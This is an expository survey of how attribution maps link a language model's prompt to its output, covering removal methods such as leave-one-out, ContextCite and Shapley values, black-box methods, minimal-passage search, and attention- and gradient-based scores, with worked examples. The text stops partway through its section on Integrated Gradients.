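# Input-output attribution in language-model interfaces: how the maps are made and how far they can be trusted

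## What an attribution map is and what it can be asked

An attribution map is a display that links parts of a language model's input to parts of its output, usually with a score for each link. Most interfaces show the links as highlights. People use these maps to check a statement against the document it came from, find where a mistake began, or catch an instruction hidden in a web page.

Suppose a user pastes a long article into an assistant, gets a summary back, and selects one sentence of the summary. The interface then highlights two sentences of the article. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar real case. Llama-3-8B answered a query about the weather in Antarctica from a text of 98 sentences, and two of them accounted for most of the effect on the response.

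The user could take that highlight to mean that the two sentences influenced the response, so that without them the model would probably have written something else, or that they support what the response says. A weaker reading is that they resemble the response, with the same names and similar phrasing. Often all three are true, and then it hardly matters which one the designers meant. The difference matters when the model gets something wrong, or when it repeats a fact it had learned long before it was given the article.

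### How a model assigns probabilities to text

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token. A program picks one, adds it to the end, and runs the model again, so everything the model writes becomes part of the input for what it writes next. Let x stand for the prompt (instructions, question and any supplied documents) and y for an output of T tokens. The probability of the whole output is the product of the probabilities at each step:

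$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here y_<t is the generated prefix, the text the model has already written when it predicts token t. A product of several hundred numbers below one is extremely small, so researchers use the sentence's log-probability, which is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens.

This lets us measure influence. MIT's *Citation tool offers a new approach to trustworthy AI-generated content* (2024) gives the example of an assistant that has a Wikipedia article on cacti and explains that spines are a defence against herbivores. The article contains the sentence "Spines provide protection from herbivores". If the assistant used that sentence, deleting it from the prompt should make the original answer much less probable. Researchers call this deletion an ablation, and some replace the text with a placeholder instead. The model does not write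 a new answer, but computes the probability of the old one given the shortened prompt. If the probability falls from 0.8 to 0.2, the log-probability drops by log 4, or about 1.39. Cohen-Wang and colleagues count a sentence as relevant when removing it changes the probability of the response by a factor of at least two, a change of about 0.69 in log-probability.

Deleting part of a text can also change the meaning of what remains. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of a text in which John lives in Boston, Charlie lives in New York, and "he" sometimes visits San Francisco. Deleting the sentence about Charlie makes "he" refer to John instead of Charlie.

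### Influence, support and resemblance

Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, gave names to two relations that the word "attribution" had run together. Contributive attribution looks for the sources that caused a model to produce an output. They defined it first for training documents, by comparison with a model trained without the document in question, and in an appendix they carried it over to the prompt: what would the output have been if this source had not been there? That is influence. A source influences an output if changing or removing the source would change the output or its probability. (Tracing an output to training data, the task for which Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Attributor*, built an interactive display, concerns the documents that formed the model and not the text in front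 of it.)

Corroborative attribution compares what a source states with what the output states. Worledge and colleagues list several tests for it: whether the output appears word for word in the source, is a fair paraphrase of it, or follows logically from it. The last two come close to the everyday idea of support, that a reader could conclude the statement from the source. Because the comparison involves only the two texts, the same passages would support a sentence whichever model wrote it.

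Resemblance is a weaker relation than support, and measuring it takes little computation. A separate program turns each sentence into a list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists, and then measures how close two lists are. Cohen-Wang and colleagues compare their own method with this and other simple ones. Even a passage that contains a statement word for word can undercut it. For example, "There is no evidence that the drug reduced deaths" contains "The drug reduced deaths".

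The difference between influence and support is clearest when a model misreads its source. MIT's article describes an assistant asked how many parameters (adjustable internal numbers) GPT-4o has. A search turns up a page that gives one trillion for GPT-4, an older model with a similar name, and the assistant reports that figure for GPT-4o. The sentence about GPT-4 influenced the false statement but does not support it. A search for supporting passages would find none, which is a useful warning, but only a map of influence would lead the user to the sentence the assistant misread.

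*Using ContextCite for LLM reliability*, a blog post by the method's developers, gives a real example. They gave the model Mistral-7B-Instruct an article on cacti and asked whether one can over-water a cactus. The model recommended letting the soil dry out between waterings, especially in winter. The map traced this advice to a passage that the model had garbled. The passage gave the advice for the growing season, and the plant is dormant in winter. The model also warned of root rot, but the map showed no source for that warning in the article. When the developers asked again without the article, the model still wrote that over-watering can rot the roots, so the warning probably came from its training. The warning is sound gardening advice. When a map shows no source for a statement, a reader has reason to check it elsewhere, but the missing source is not evidence that the statement is false.

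The opposite case, where a passage supports the answer without measurably influencing it, is harder to judge. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) considers a question about pandas, a software library for tables of data. The supplied documentation correctly states that `df.append()` works in version 1.x. A model that had already learned this in training would give the same answer without the passage, so the passage gets a score near zero. Trinh and colleagues treat this as a failure, because they want a score to reflect the knowledge in a passage whether or not the model already has it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their own method does the same, and describe this as an unintuitive consequence of measuring influence.

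By the definition of influence given above, the near-zero score is correct, because deleting the passage would have changed nothing. But Trinh and colleagues are right that, in practice, a user looking for evidence may discard a passage that proves the point, because a low score looks the same whether the passage was irrelevant or relevant but unnecessary.

The user also cannot tell whether the model used the document by comparing the answer with it. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Attribution Blind Spot* that when a retrieved document overlaps with a model's training data, the model can produce the same faithful-looking text from either, so the output alone cannot show which one it used.

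### One word, several maps

Even a user who only wants to know about influence has to specify more than that. In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) asks what explains the word "noir" when a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". Nguyen gets different maps even though the model, the prompt and the attribution method stay the same.

If every earlier token can receive a score, most of the weight falls on "Le chien est". This is reasonable, because those three words make a masculine adjective a likely continuation and were part of the model's input when it chose "noir". If only the English prompt can receive a score, and the French words stay fixed, the weight moves to "black". Most people would expect this answer, because they wanted to know where the meaning came from. Another version explains the whole French sentence at once and spreads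 the scores over the English words.

The first two maps are each right about something, but a reader who mistakes one for the other can draw the wrong conclusion. Nguyen imagines a practitioner who finds an invented fact in a summary and runs an attribution method on it. The method gives most of the weight to the summary's own preceding words and little to the source document. The practitioner concludes that the document had nothing to do with the error, which doesn't follow, because the map only shows which tokens helped to predict the next one, and the summary's own words compete with the document for the score. To find the part of the document behind the error, the practitioner would have to hold the summary's earlier words fixed and score only the document.

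So any map rests on a few choices, which interfaces seldom display:

- **The target**, the piece of output to explain. It can be a single token, a phrase, a sentence or the whole response.
- **The quantity scored.** Log-probability is common, but a method may also use the probability itself or the logit, the model's raw score for a token before conversion to a probability. (Confusingly, "logit" also names the quantity log(p/(1−p)) for a probability p, which stretches the range from 0 to 1 over the whole number line.) The choice is not a formality: in Nguyen's experiments, switching between these quantities changed the ranking of the prompt's tokens.
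- **The parts that may receive a score**, and how finely to cut them. A source can be a word, a sentence or an entire document. Worledge and colleagues give the prompt "What are the lunar phases? What is a lunar eclipse? Explain like I'm five." They treat the two questions as one source and the request for simplicity as another. Someone has to decide on those boundaries, since nothing in the text fixes them.
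- **What stays fixed.** A fixed part remains in the model's input as it was, but the method neither varies it nor gives it a score.

Nguyen adds how the model generates text, because some newer models refine a whole passage in several rounds instead of writing from left to right.

An attribution map can miss a real dependence because of what the method holds fixed. Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe a response that reads "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old", written from a document that mentions the year of birth. To explain the second sentence, their method keeps the first one in place. The model can then work out the age from the first sentence, so removing the birth year from the document may make little difference, even though the first sentence got the year from the document.

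### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's faithfulness from its plausibility, a distinction that most of the later work relies on. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects the process by which the model reached its output. For an attribution map, this means how well the scores match what the output depended on. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to a person.

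A map can be plausible but unfaithful, or faithful but implausible. A highlight on a sentence that plainly supports the answer looks convincing even if the model never relied on that sentence. In the cactus example, the highlighted advice was for the wrong season, so a user might well dismiss the map as broken, although it showed the source of the error. Jacovi and Goldberg regard an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful as possibly the worst case. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

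They also argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspection, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Better performance by users does not show that an explanation is faithful either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the maps that highlight content words and would make better decisions, even though the highlights had no connection with what the model relied on.

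This argument is persuasive within its limits. In practice, it means treating a map of influence as a prediction about the model, and testing it by changing the input and seeing what happens to the output. Jacovi and Goldberg do not expect any method to pass every such test, because any explanation simplifies the model and will be wrong somewhere. They would rather researchers measured how faithful a method is for different models, tasks and kinds of input than kept producing counterexamples to show that it is not perfectly faithful.

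### Three ways of making a map

Some methods remove parts of the input, one at a time or in many combinations, and record how the probability of the output changes. *ContextCite* is one example. These methods measure influence fairly directly, but they require running the model many times.

Another family of methods uses the model's internal values as it processes the text. Some of these methods use attention weights, which set how much information the model draws from each position in its input. Others use gradients, which measure how quickly the output's score would change if the numbers representing an input token changed slightly. These methods don't require removing any text from the prompt, and they often take little compute. Researchers have to check whether the resulting scores agree with the effect of actually removing the text.

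In the remaining family, a model or a matching program supplies the links. An assistant may write citations as it answers, or a second program may pair each sentence of the finished answer with a passage that supports or resembles it. These links mostly concern support, and evaluators mostly judge them on that basis. A model can also state which information its answer depended on, which researchers call self-attribution. This is a claim about influence, so it needs a separate test. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) argues that when a user has suggested an answer, the model's statement is useful only if it correctly reports whether its answer depended on the suggestion, because the user can already see whether the model agreed.

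## Maps made by removing parts of the prompt

Leave-one-out is the simplest removal method. It deletes one source at a time and records how far the log-probability of the original output falls. For source i the score is

$$a_i = \log p(y \mid x) - \log p(y \mid x_{\setminus i})$$

where x∖i is the prompt without source i. A negative score means that the output became more probable once the source was gone. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same log ratio to score single prompt tokens.

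A single pass over the prompt and the finished output gives the probability of every output token. With d sources, leave-one-out takes d + 1 passes, one with the full prompt and one for each deletion. Explaining one answer takes 31 passes for a page of 30 sentences, which is manageable, but 5,001 passes over a very long prompt for a file of 5,000 sentences.

Methods differ in how they remove a sentence from the prompt. ContextCite deletes its tokens. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) also tries a method that overwrites the sentence with end-of-text markers, and ReAGent, which replaces it with words predicted by a second language model. The predicted words keep the prompt looking like ordinary text. This matters because the model's output may change in response to a mangled prompt as well as to the missing information.

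### When two sentences state the same fact

Suppose two sentences in a document state the same fact. The model gives the answer a probability of 0.90 if the prompt contains at least one of them, and 0.10 if it contains neither. The table lists the four possible prompts and the logit, log(p/(1−p)), of each probability. The last two columns come from a linear fit, explained below.

| Sentences in the prompt | Probability | Logit | Logit from the fit | Probability from the fit |
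|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 | −2.2 | −1.1 | 0.25 |
| First only | 0.90 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 0.75 |
| Second only | 0.90 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 0.75 |
| Both | 0.90 | 2.2 | 3.3 | 0.96 |

Leave-one-out starts from the full prompt and deletes the first sentence. The probability stays at 0.90, so the sentence scores zero. The second sentence scores zero for the same reason. The user therefore sees a blank map, even though the answer depended heavily on the document.

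Repetition is common in real prompts, because news stories repeat their main point and search results overlap. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) gives an example of the same failure in choosing which passages to keep in a prompt. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes it for teams of AI agents. When every agent has an identical clone, removing any one agent changes nothing, so leave-one-out gives no credit to any of them.

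One remedy is to look at all four prompts and fit a simple formula to them:

$$\text{logit} \approx b + w_1 v_1 + w_2 v_2$$

Here v₁ is 1 if the first sentence is present and 0 if it is absent, and v₂ does the same for the second. Least squares gives the b, w₁ and w₂ that minimize the sum of the squared errors. When all combinations are equally represented, each weight is the average logit with the sentence minus the average logit without it. With the first sentence, both logits are 2.2. Without it, they are −2.2 and 2.2, which average zero. So each sentence gets a weight of about 2.2, and b is −1.1.

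Both sentences now receive credit, but the formula is off by 1.1 logits for every prompt, because a sum of separate contributions cannot represent a case where either sentence alone is enough. For the full prompt it predicts −1.1 + 2.2 + 2.2 = 3.3, and the true value is 2.2.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. Imagine starting with no sources and adding them one at a time. Each source gets credit for the change it brings when it arrives, and its Shapley value is the average of that credit over every possible order of arrival. Written over subsets S of the other sources, with f(S) for the logit when only the sources in S are present, the value of source i is

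$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{d} \sum_{k=1}^{d} \frac{1}{\binom{d-1}{k-1}} \sum_{|S| = k-1} \left[ f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S) \right]$$

The example has two orders. If the first sentence arrives first, it raises the logit from −2.2 to 2.2, a gain of 4.4, and the second sentence then adds nothing. In the other order the second sentence gets the 4.4. Each therefore averages 2.2, and together they account for the whole difference between an empty prompt and a full one. (On the probability scale, each gets 0.40 of the total change of 0.80.)

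With two sources, Shapley values always equal the weights of this fit, but with three copies of the fact they differ. A copy matters only if the other two are absent. This happens in one of the four combinations of the others, so the fit gives the copy 4.4/4, or about 1.1. The copy comes first in a third of the possible orders, so its Shapley value is 4.4/3, or about 1.5. With five copies, the fitted weight is about 0.27 and the Shapley value is 0.88. If a document repeats a fact often enough, the fact can nearly disappear from either map, but its scores shrink much faster in the fitted one.

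*Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* (2026) states the general rule that m interchangeable copies of a feature each get 1/m of its Shapley credit. In an experiment with a malware detector, adding an exact copy of each feature the detector used moved roughly half the credit to the copies without changing the detector's predictions. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) works through the same two-player case with two identical AI models and criticizes Shapley values for hiding the redundancy. Each model gets half the credit, with no indication that either could replace the other.

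That objection is fair, but it applies to any map that gives each source a single number. Leave-one-out correctly shows that the model would still give the answer if either sentence alone were removed, while Shapley values correctly show that the two sentences together produced it. Shapley values are more useful to a user who wants to know where the answer came from, but computing them exactly by brute force is infeasible for a long prompt because each added source doubles the number of subsets.

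### ContextCite

Cohen-Wang and colleagues named the task of tracing a response back to the supplied text "context attribution". Their method, ContextCite, fits a formula like the one above, but to a small random sample of prompts instead of all of them. It works as follows:

1. Split the supplied text into d sources, usually sentences.
2. Choose n random subsets. In effect, flip a fair coin for each source to decide whether it stays.
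3. For each subset, build the shortened prompt and compute the probability of the original response.
4. Convert each probability to a logit. A probability cannot leave the range from 0 to 1, but a straight-line formula can, so logits are easier to fit.
5. Fit a linear formula with LASSO, a form of least squares that charges a price for every nonzero weight.
6. Use the weights as the attribution scores.

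The fitted formula is a surrogate model, a simple stand-in that predicts how the language model's output would change if some sources were missing. Writing g(v_j) for the logit measured with subset v_j, LASSO chooses the weights that minimise

$$\sum_{j=1}^{n} \left( g(v_j) - b - w \cdot v_j \right)^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{d} |w_i|$$

where a larger λ pushes more of the weights to exactly zero.

ContextCite used 32 ablations for the 98 sentences of the Antarctica example, where leave-one-out would have needed 99 passes. Ordinary least squares would fail here because there are 98 unknown weights and only 32 measurements, so infinitely many formulas fit the data perfectly. LASSO avoids this problem by assuming that only a few sentences matter. Cohen-Wang and colleagues checked this assumption on news summaries and question answering, and found that the number of relevant sentences was often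 small even in long texts. When they tested the surrogates on ablations held back from the fit, those fitted with LASSO predicted the results accurately after only a few ablations.

The Antarctica response also fit a linear formula well. Its measured logits fell into four clusters, one for each combination of keeping or removing the two important sentences, and the effect of removing both was about the sum of the effects of removing each alone. In the redundancy example, where the sentences are duplicates, three of the four combinations have the same logit, and no choice of weights reproduces that. Testing the surrogate on held-back ablations would reveal this poor fit, which a highlight drawn from the weights alone would not show.

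Each random subset removes about half the document, so a weight describes a sentence's average effect in these shortened versions, whereas the model wrote its answer from the full text. Removing so much text is how ContextCite can credit duplicates that leave-one-out misses, but it also often separates pronouns from the sentences that explain them, as in the example of John and Charlie. The LASSO penalty then shrinks the weights and drops the small ones, so a sentence without a highlight may have had a weak effect, or may have shared its effect with several copies. Even so, in the developers' own removal tests, ContextCite with 32 ablations matched or beat leave-one-out and several methods that need less computation.

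To explain one statement instead of the whole response, ContextCite replaces the probability of the response with the probability of the selected tokens r_i to r_j, given the response so far:

$$p(r_i, \ldots, r_j \mid C, Q, r_1, \ldots, r_{i-1})$$

C is the supplied text and Q is the question. Each pass gives the probability of every token in the response, so the method can reuse the same 32 passes for every sentence and repeat only the fit. This makes it practical for an interface where a user clicks on one sentence after another.

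The quantity scored changes slightly with the length of the target. For a single word with a probability p near 1, the logit, log(p/(1−p)), can differ greatly from the log-probability, log p. A long sentence has a tiny probability, so 1−p is almost 1 and the two are practically equal.

### Cutting the cost

Running a model 32 extra times per question adds a lot of computation for a product that answers thousands of questions an hour. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) speeds up leave-one-out with three techniques. First, it reuses earlier computation. A model reads from left to right, so if only sentence 50 is removed, its internal values for the first 49 are still valid. Second, it scores large blocks such as paragraphs, then scores single sentences only within the blocks that matter. Third, it uses a smaller model in place of the large one. Together, the techniques can make the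 calculation more than 300 times faster while staying closer to the true leave-one-out scores than earlier attribution methods.

Faster versions of leave-one-out can still miss the model's dependence on a fact that appears twice in the prompt, because deleting one copy leaves the other. If both copies are in the same paragraph, deleting the whole paragraph reveals the dependence, but deleting its sentences one at a time does not. The smaller model may also have learned different things in training and so depend on different sentences than the larger one.

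Other work reduces the number of runs. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies how many model calls are enough to approximate every leave-one-out score at once, and its proof assumes that the model satisfies a stability condition. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) uses the results so far to choose each new ablation. Long prompts are still slow to trace. According to *AttnTrace* (2025), TracLLM, a removal method built for long prompts, takes hundreds of seconds to trace one response.

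In *TokenShapley*, Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compute exact Shapley values, but for a much simpler predictor than the language model. The predictor stores every token of the document along with a numerical representation of the words before it. To explain a token in the response, it finds the places in the document where the preceding words are most similar to the response so far, and predicts the next token by a vote among them. The time needed to compute Shapley values for this vote grows with the square of the number of document tokens, instead of doubling with each added token. Xiao and colleagues report 11 to 23% better accuracy at token-level attribution than earlier methods.

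However, the scores describe the vote, not the language model. A document token can get a positive score only if it is identical to the response token. If a model reads "born in 1990" and writes that someone is 34, the "1990" cannot get a positive score for the "34". The method is therefore good at finding where a name or number appears in the document, but what it measures is closer to resemblance than to influence.

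### Models that hide their probabilities

All the methods that score a fixed response need its probability, but many companies offer their models only through a service that returns text. That text varies from run to run even when the prompt stays the same, so comparing one answer from before a change to the prompt with one from after it shows little about the effect of the change.

Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, compare whole collections of answers. Their method, Distribution-Based Sensitivity Analysis, replaces a word with a close neighbour: "accused" might become "charged" or "indicted". In their implementation, GPT-4 suggests the replacements, and the model under study answers both the original and the altered prompt 40 times. The method converts the answers to lists of numbers, as in measuring resemblance, and computes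 the energy distance between the two collections:

$$E = 2A - B - C$$

A is the average distance between an original answer and an answer to the altered prompt. B is the average distance between two original answers, and C is the average distance between two answers to the altered prompt. If the replacement made no difference, answers from different collections are about as far apart as answers from the same collection, so E is close to zero.

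To test whether a given distance E could be due to chance, the method pools all the answers, splits them at random into two new collections, and recomputes E, repeating this 500 times. The p-value is the share of these random splits that give an E at least as large as the real one. The word's final score is the average over its replacements and over the places where it occurs.

Testing three replacements for each of 100 different words in a prompt takes about 12,000 answers to altered prompts. With so many separate tests at the usual 5% threshold, some replacements will appear to matter just by chance.

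The scores measure only sensitivity to small changes of wording, so a word can be essential to the answer and still score near zero if replacing it with a synonym leaves the answer much the same. In a clinical example, the display highlights the five top-scoring words in a patient's description, but none has a statistically significant effect. Rauba and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence that the model is stable, but a doctor who saw only the colours could conclude the opposite.

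Rauba and colleagues also applied the method to seven models and compared the resulting rankings of a prompt's words. The rank correlations between models, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, ranged from −0.07 to 0.44. The correlation between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 was 0.14. The researchers attribute the low correlations to real differences between models, but noise would also produce them. Repeating the analysis on a single model would help to distinguish between these explanations.

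Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, do the demanding work in advance. They use 20,000 queries to collect prompts and responses from the target model, then train a separate network to score how well a prompt and a response fit together. The score, called an energy, should be low for real pairs and high for mismatched ones. The mismatched pairs include fragments of a prompt combined with fragments of a response to a different prompt, so the network has to learn which sentences go together, not just which topics.

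A second network, the interpreter, then learns to select prompt sentences for a chosen output sentence. Its training rewards short selections that fit the output sentence well and leave only sentences that fit it badly. Once trained, the interpreter needs no further calls to the target model. The whole system, called ESCI, has about 181 million parameters, which is tiny by the standards of language models.

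To test it, Rezaee and colleagues gave models lists of facts about a person and asked for a biography. For a chosen sentence of the biography, they had the model write a new biography from only the selected facts, and another from the remaining facts. A separate program scored how strongly each new text implied the chosen sentence. The gap between the two scores should be large if the selection was right. They repeated the comparison using the log-probability of the original sentence, which was available because both test models have open weights.

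| Method | Llama-3.1-8B, implied meaning | Gemma-2-9B, implied meaning | Llama-3.1-8B, log-probability | Gemma-2-9B, log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESCI | 0.108 | 0.228 | 0.124 | 0.204 |
| LIME, text only | 0.131 | 0.250 | 0.421 | 0.421 |
| Matching words | 0.060 | 0.180 | 0.725 | 0.725 |
| The model's own selection | 0.066 | 0.289 | −0.147 | 0.014 |
| Random selection | −0.244 | −0.283 | −0.180 | −0.130 |

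LIME is an older surrogate method that, like ContextCite, fits a linear formula to ablations of one prompt. The version used here compares newly written texts and does not need probabilities. ESCI clearly beats random selection and comes close to LIME on implied meaning, which Rezaee and colleagues consider the better measure because models paraphrase freely. They also write that ESCI does better than the models' explanations of themselves, but on that measure this is true only for Llama, since Gemma's own selection scored 0.289 against ESCI's 0.228. On log-probability, simple word matching does best by a wide margin, probably because a biography written from a list of facts repeats much of the list.

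For GPT-4o mini, the only closed model in the study, the published comparison is between ESCI's scores and the judgments of other language models. ESCI's top sentence was among Gemini 2.5 Flash's top choices 75% of the time, which measures how plausible ESCI's choices are. In one case, a user asked why people say "half a dozen" instead of "six" and requested an explanation suited to a five-year-old. For one sentence of the reply, ESCI gave 0.82 to the request for simplicity and 0.18 to the question, while Gemini gave 0.20 and 0.80. Either could be right, and agreement between models can't settle which, though removing each sentence of the prompt in turn could.

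The saving also depends on how many queries LIME is allowed. Rezaee and colleagues allow it 1,000 per prompt, so LIME's total reaches their 20,000 training queries after 20 prompts. At 32 queries per prompt, that would take 625 prompts. Because ESCI learns mainly from which prompts and responses occur together, they describe its results as observational, and as possible evidence of a causal link, not proof.

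### The smallest passage that gives the same answer

A different approach looks for a short passage that is enough by itself, instead of scoring sentences. Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026), in *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*, developed BLIP while working with journalists on a statewide database of police use of force. The journalists need to find officers' names in case files dozens of pages long and check what the model extracted.

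BLIP counts a passage as verifiable if the same model, given the same question and only that passage, returns an equivalent answer. Another call to a language model checks whether differently worded answers are equivalent. A passage is minimal if removing any one of its sentences changes the answer. These tests don't require access to the model's probabilities.

BLIP first cuts the text into 20 blocks and ranks them by their similarity to the question and answer. It adds blocks in that order until the model gives its original answer again. If about eight blocks are not enough, it switches to a binary search over the ranking. It then works backwards from the end of the remaining text, deleting one sentence, then two, then four, as long as the answer stays the same. When a deletion changes the answer, BLIP restores that text and goes back to deleting one sentence at a time. It repeats the whole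 pass until it can't delete anything more without changing the answer.

In the redundancy example, BLIP would return only one of the two sentences. If both reached the second phase, it would keep the earlier one, because it starts deleting from the end. The user would then have a sentence to read, whereas leave-one-out would leave the map blank. The result wouldn't show that the document confirms the fact elsewhere, but BLIP can search for further passages on request.

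In three of the test collections, the passages made up 3 to 8% of the text, and finding them cost little more than asking the original question. Deleting sentences one by one from the full text took over two hours on scientific papers of about 9,000 tokens and cost more than 100 times as much as asking the question. The passages always reproduced the answer because BLIP returns only passages that pass this test. When Lin and colleagues instead asked GPT-4o to name the relevant sentences, its selection reproduced the answer in about 74% of cases.

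A model can produce the right answer from a passage that doesn't support it. Lin and colleagues describe a question about the year a paper appeared, which the model can answer from a reference-list entry for another paper from the same year. If the question asks for the average of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the number 3 alone is a minimal passage. A model that already knows the answer from training may need no passage at all. BLIP therefore shows that a passage is enough for the model to produce the answer, but not that the passage supports it. Nor does BLIP show that the passage influenced the original answer, since the model may have relied on another one when it read the full document.

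Eight people then judged answers about four documents: a police report, a legal document, a scientific paper and a financial report. Each person worked with BLIP's passages, with passages chosen by similarity search, and with no passages. They rated how useful the passages were in supporting the answer on a scale from 1 to 5, and BLIP averaged 4.75 against 3.1 for similarity search. They judged that BLIP's passages contained the right amount of information 82% of the time, against 21% for similarity search. Without passages, they often used keyword search, typically trying about two searches and skimming 18 matches.

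One complaint was that a passage called an involved officer the "reporting officer", which left it unclear whether he had used force himself. Another was that long passages were hard to read, and one participant wanted highlights that connected each part of the passage to a part of the answer. The study had only eight participants, and it recorded their opinions of the passages, not how often they caught a wrong answer.

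## Maps computed from attention and gradients

Maps made from attention weights or gradients avoid most of the repeated model runs that removal methods need, but an argument or a test must show that their scores reflect the input's influence on the output.

### Attention weights

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers and revises these lists in a series of layers. In every layer, several attention heads carry information between positions. A head compares the current position with itself and all earlier ones, turns the comparisons into weights that add up to 1, and uses the weights to average the content at those positions:

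$$\lambda_i = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_j \exp(q \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}, \qquad o = \sum_i \lambda_i v_i$$

The head compares the query q with each key k_i, both lists of d numbers. The value v_i is the content at position i, and o is the head's output.

These weights can be shown to users without further processing, since the model has already computed them. They look like shares of credit because they are never negative and add up to 1. If a head puts most of its weight on "black" while the model writes "noir", the weights seem to show where the word came from.

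An attention weight multiplies a value vector, so a token with a large weight can still contribute little if its value is small. Suppose a head gives a comma a weight of 0.9 and a name a weight of 0.1. If the comma's value has a length of 0.1 and the name's has a length of 5, the comma contributes 0.09 to the output and the name contributes 0.5, but a display of the weights alone would highlight the comma.

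The layers cause a second problem. After the first layer, the list at each position also holds information from earlier positions, so a head in layer 20 that draws on a full stop may be collecting the content of the whole sentence before it. A method called attention rollout tries to correct for this by multiplying the tables of weights from successive layers to trace them back to the original tokens. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) objects that rollout still ignores the values and the processing between attention steps. It cites earlier experiments in which transformers worked surprisingly well with attention patterns that stayed the same whatever the text.

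### The dispute of 2019

Researchers were arguing about attention maps before large language models were common. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied small networks that classified texts or answered questions, most of which added a single attention step to an older design that reads text word by word in both directions. They reasoned that if attention explained the predictions, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and changing the weights should change the predictions.

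Neither held consistently. On film reviews, the rank correlation between attention and gradients averaged 0.37, and between attention and leave-one-out about 0.30. For sorting newsgroup posts into hockey and baseball, both were below 0.15. Jain and Wallace also took the weights from a trained network and searched for very different ones that gave the same result. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste", as in "what a waste of time", while the substitute weights highlighted "was" and left the prediction unchanged.

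In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted Jain and Wallace's correlations but objected to their substitution experiment. Jain and Wallace had chosen new attention weights separately for each text, detached from the parts of the network that compute them, so no actual model had produced the alternative maps. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained whole networks to imitate the original predictions with different attention. This worked on some datasets, though the maps differed less from the originals than in the earlier experiment.

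They then passed the weights to a simpler network that processed each word in isolation. On film reviews, this network scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights for all words, and 0.700 with the imitators' weights, on an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1. The original weights therefore contained information about which words mattered. But Wiegreffe and Pinter also found that on two news datasets, a network with fixed, equal weights did almost as well as one with learned attention, so the weights can explain very little there.

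They concluded that the answer depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one. A map of influence has to be faithful, so Jain and Wallace's warning holds, and an attention heatmap is weak evidence of what a prediction depended on. But the weights were also found to be informative, so a method might be able to learn how to use them.

### Gradients

Gradient methods measure how fast the output's score changes with each token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token before the first layer. Following Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, write q for the model's score for the output token y_t, such as its logit. The gradient for input token i is

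$$g(x_i) = \nabla_{x_i}\, q(y_t \mid x)$$

It has one entry for each number in the embedding. A backward pass, which works from the output back to the input, computes the gradients of all input tokens at once. There are two common ways to turn a gradient into a single score:

$$S_{\text{norm}}(x_i) = \lVert g(x_i) \rVert_1, \qquad S_{\text{g×i}}(x_i) = g(x_i) \cdot x_i$$

The gradient norm is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. Gradient × input multiplies each entry by the matching number in the embedding and adds the results. For an embedding of (2, −1) and a gradient of (0.5, 0.3), the norm is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8, and gradient × input is 1.0 − 0.3 = 0.7.

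The norm shows how sensitive the output is to small changes in the token, but not whether the token made the output more or less likely. Gradient × input has a sign, and it estimates how far the score would fall if the embedding shrank to zero, assuming the slope stays constant. If the model were linear, the estimate would be exact, and it would equal the leave-one-out score computed by setting the token's embedding to zero instead of deleting the token.

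Neural networks are nonlinear, so a slope measured at one point can be misleading. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 from then on. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets no credit, although lowering x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

### Integrated Gradients

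Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, measures the slope along a whole path. It starts from a baseline x′, an input meant to contain no information, and moves in a straight line to the real input x. The score for input number i is its total change multiplied by its average slope along the way:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

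In the example, the path runs from 0 to 2. The slope is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying this average by the input's change of 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the change in the output.

This is an instance of a general property called completeness:

$$\sum_i \text{IG}_i = F(x) - F(x')$$

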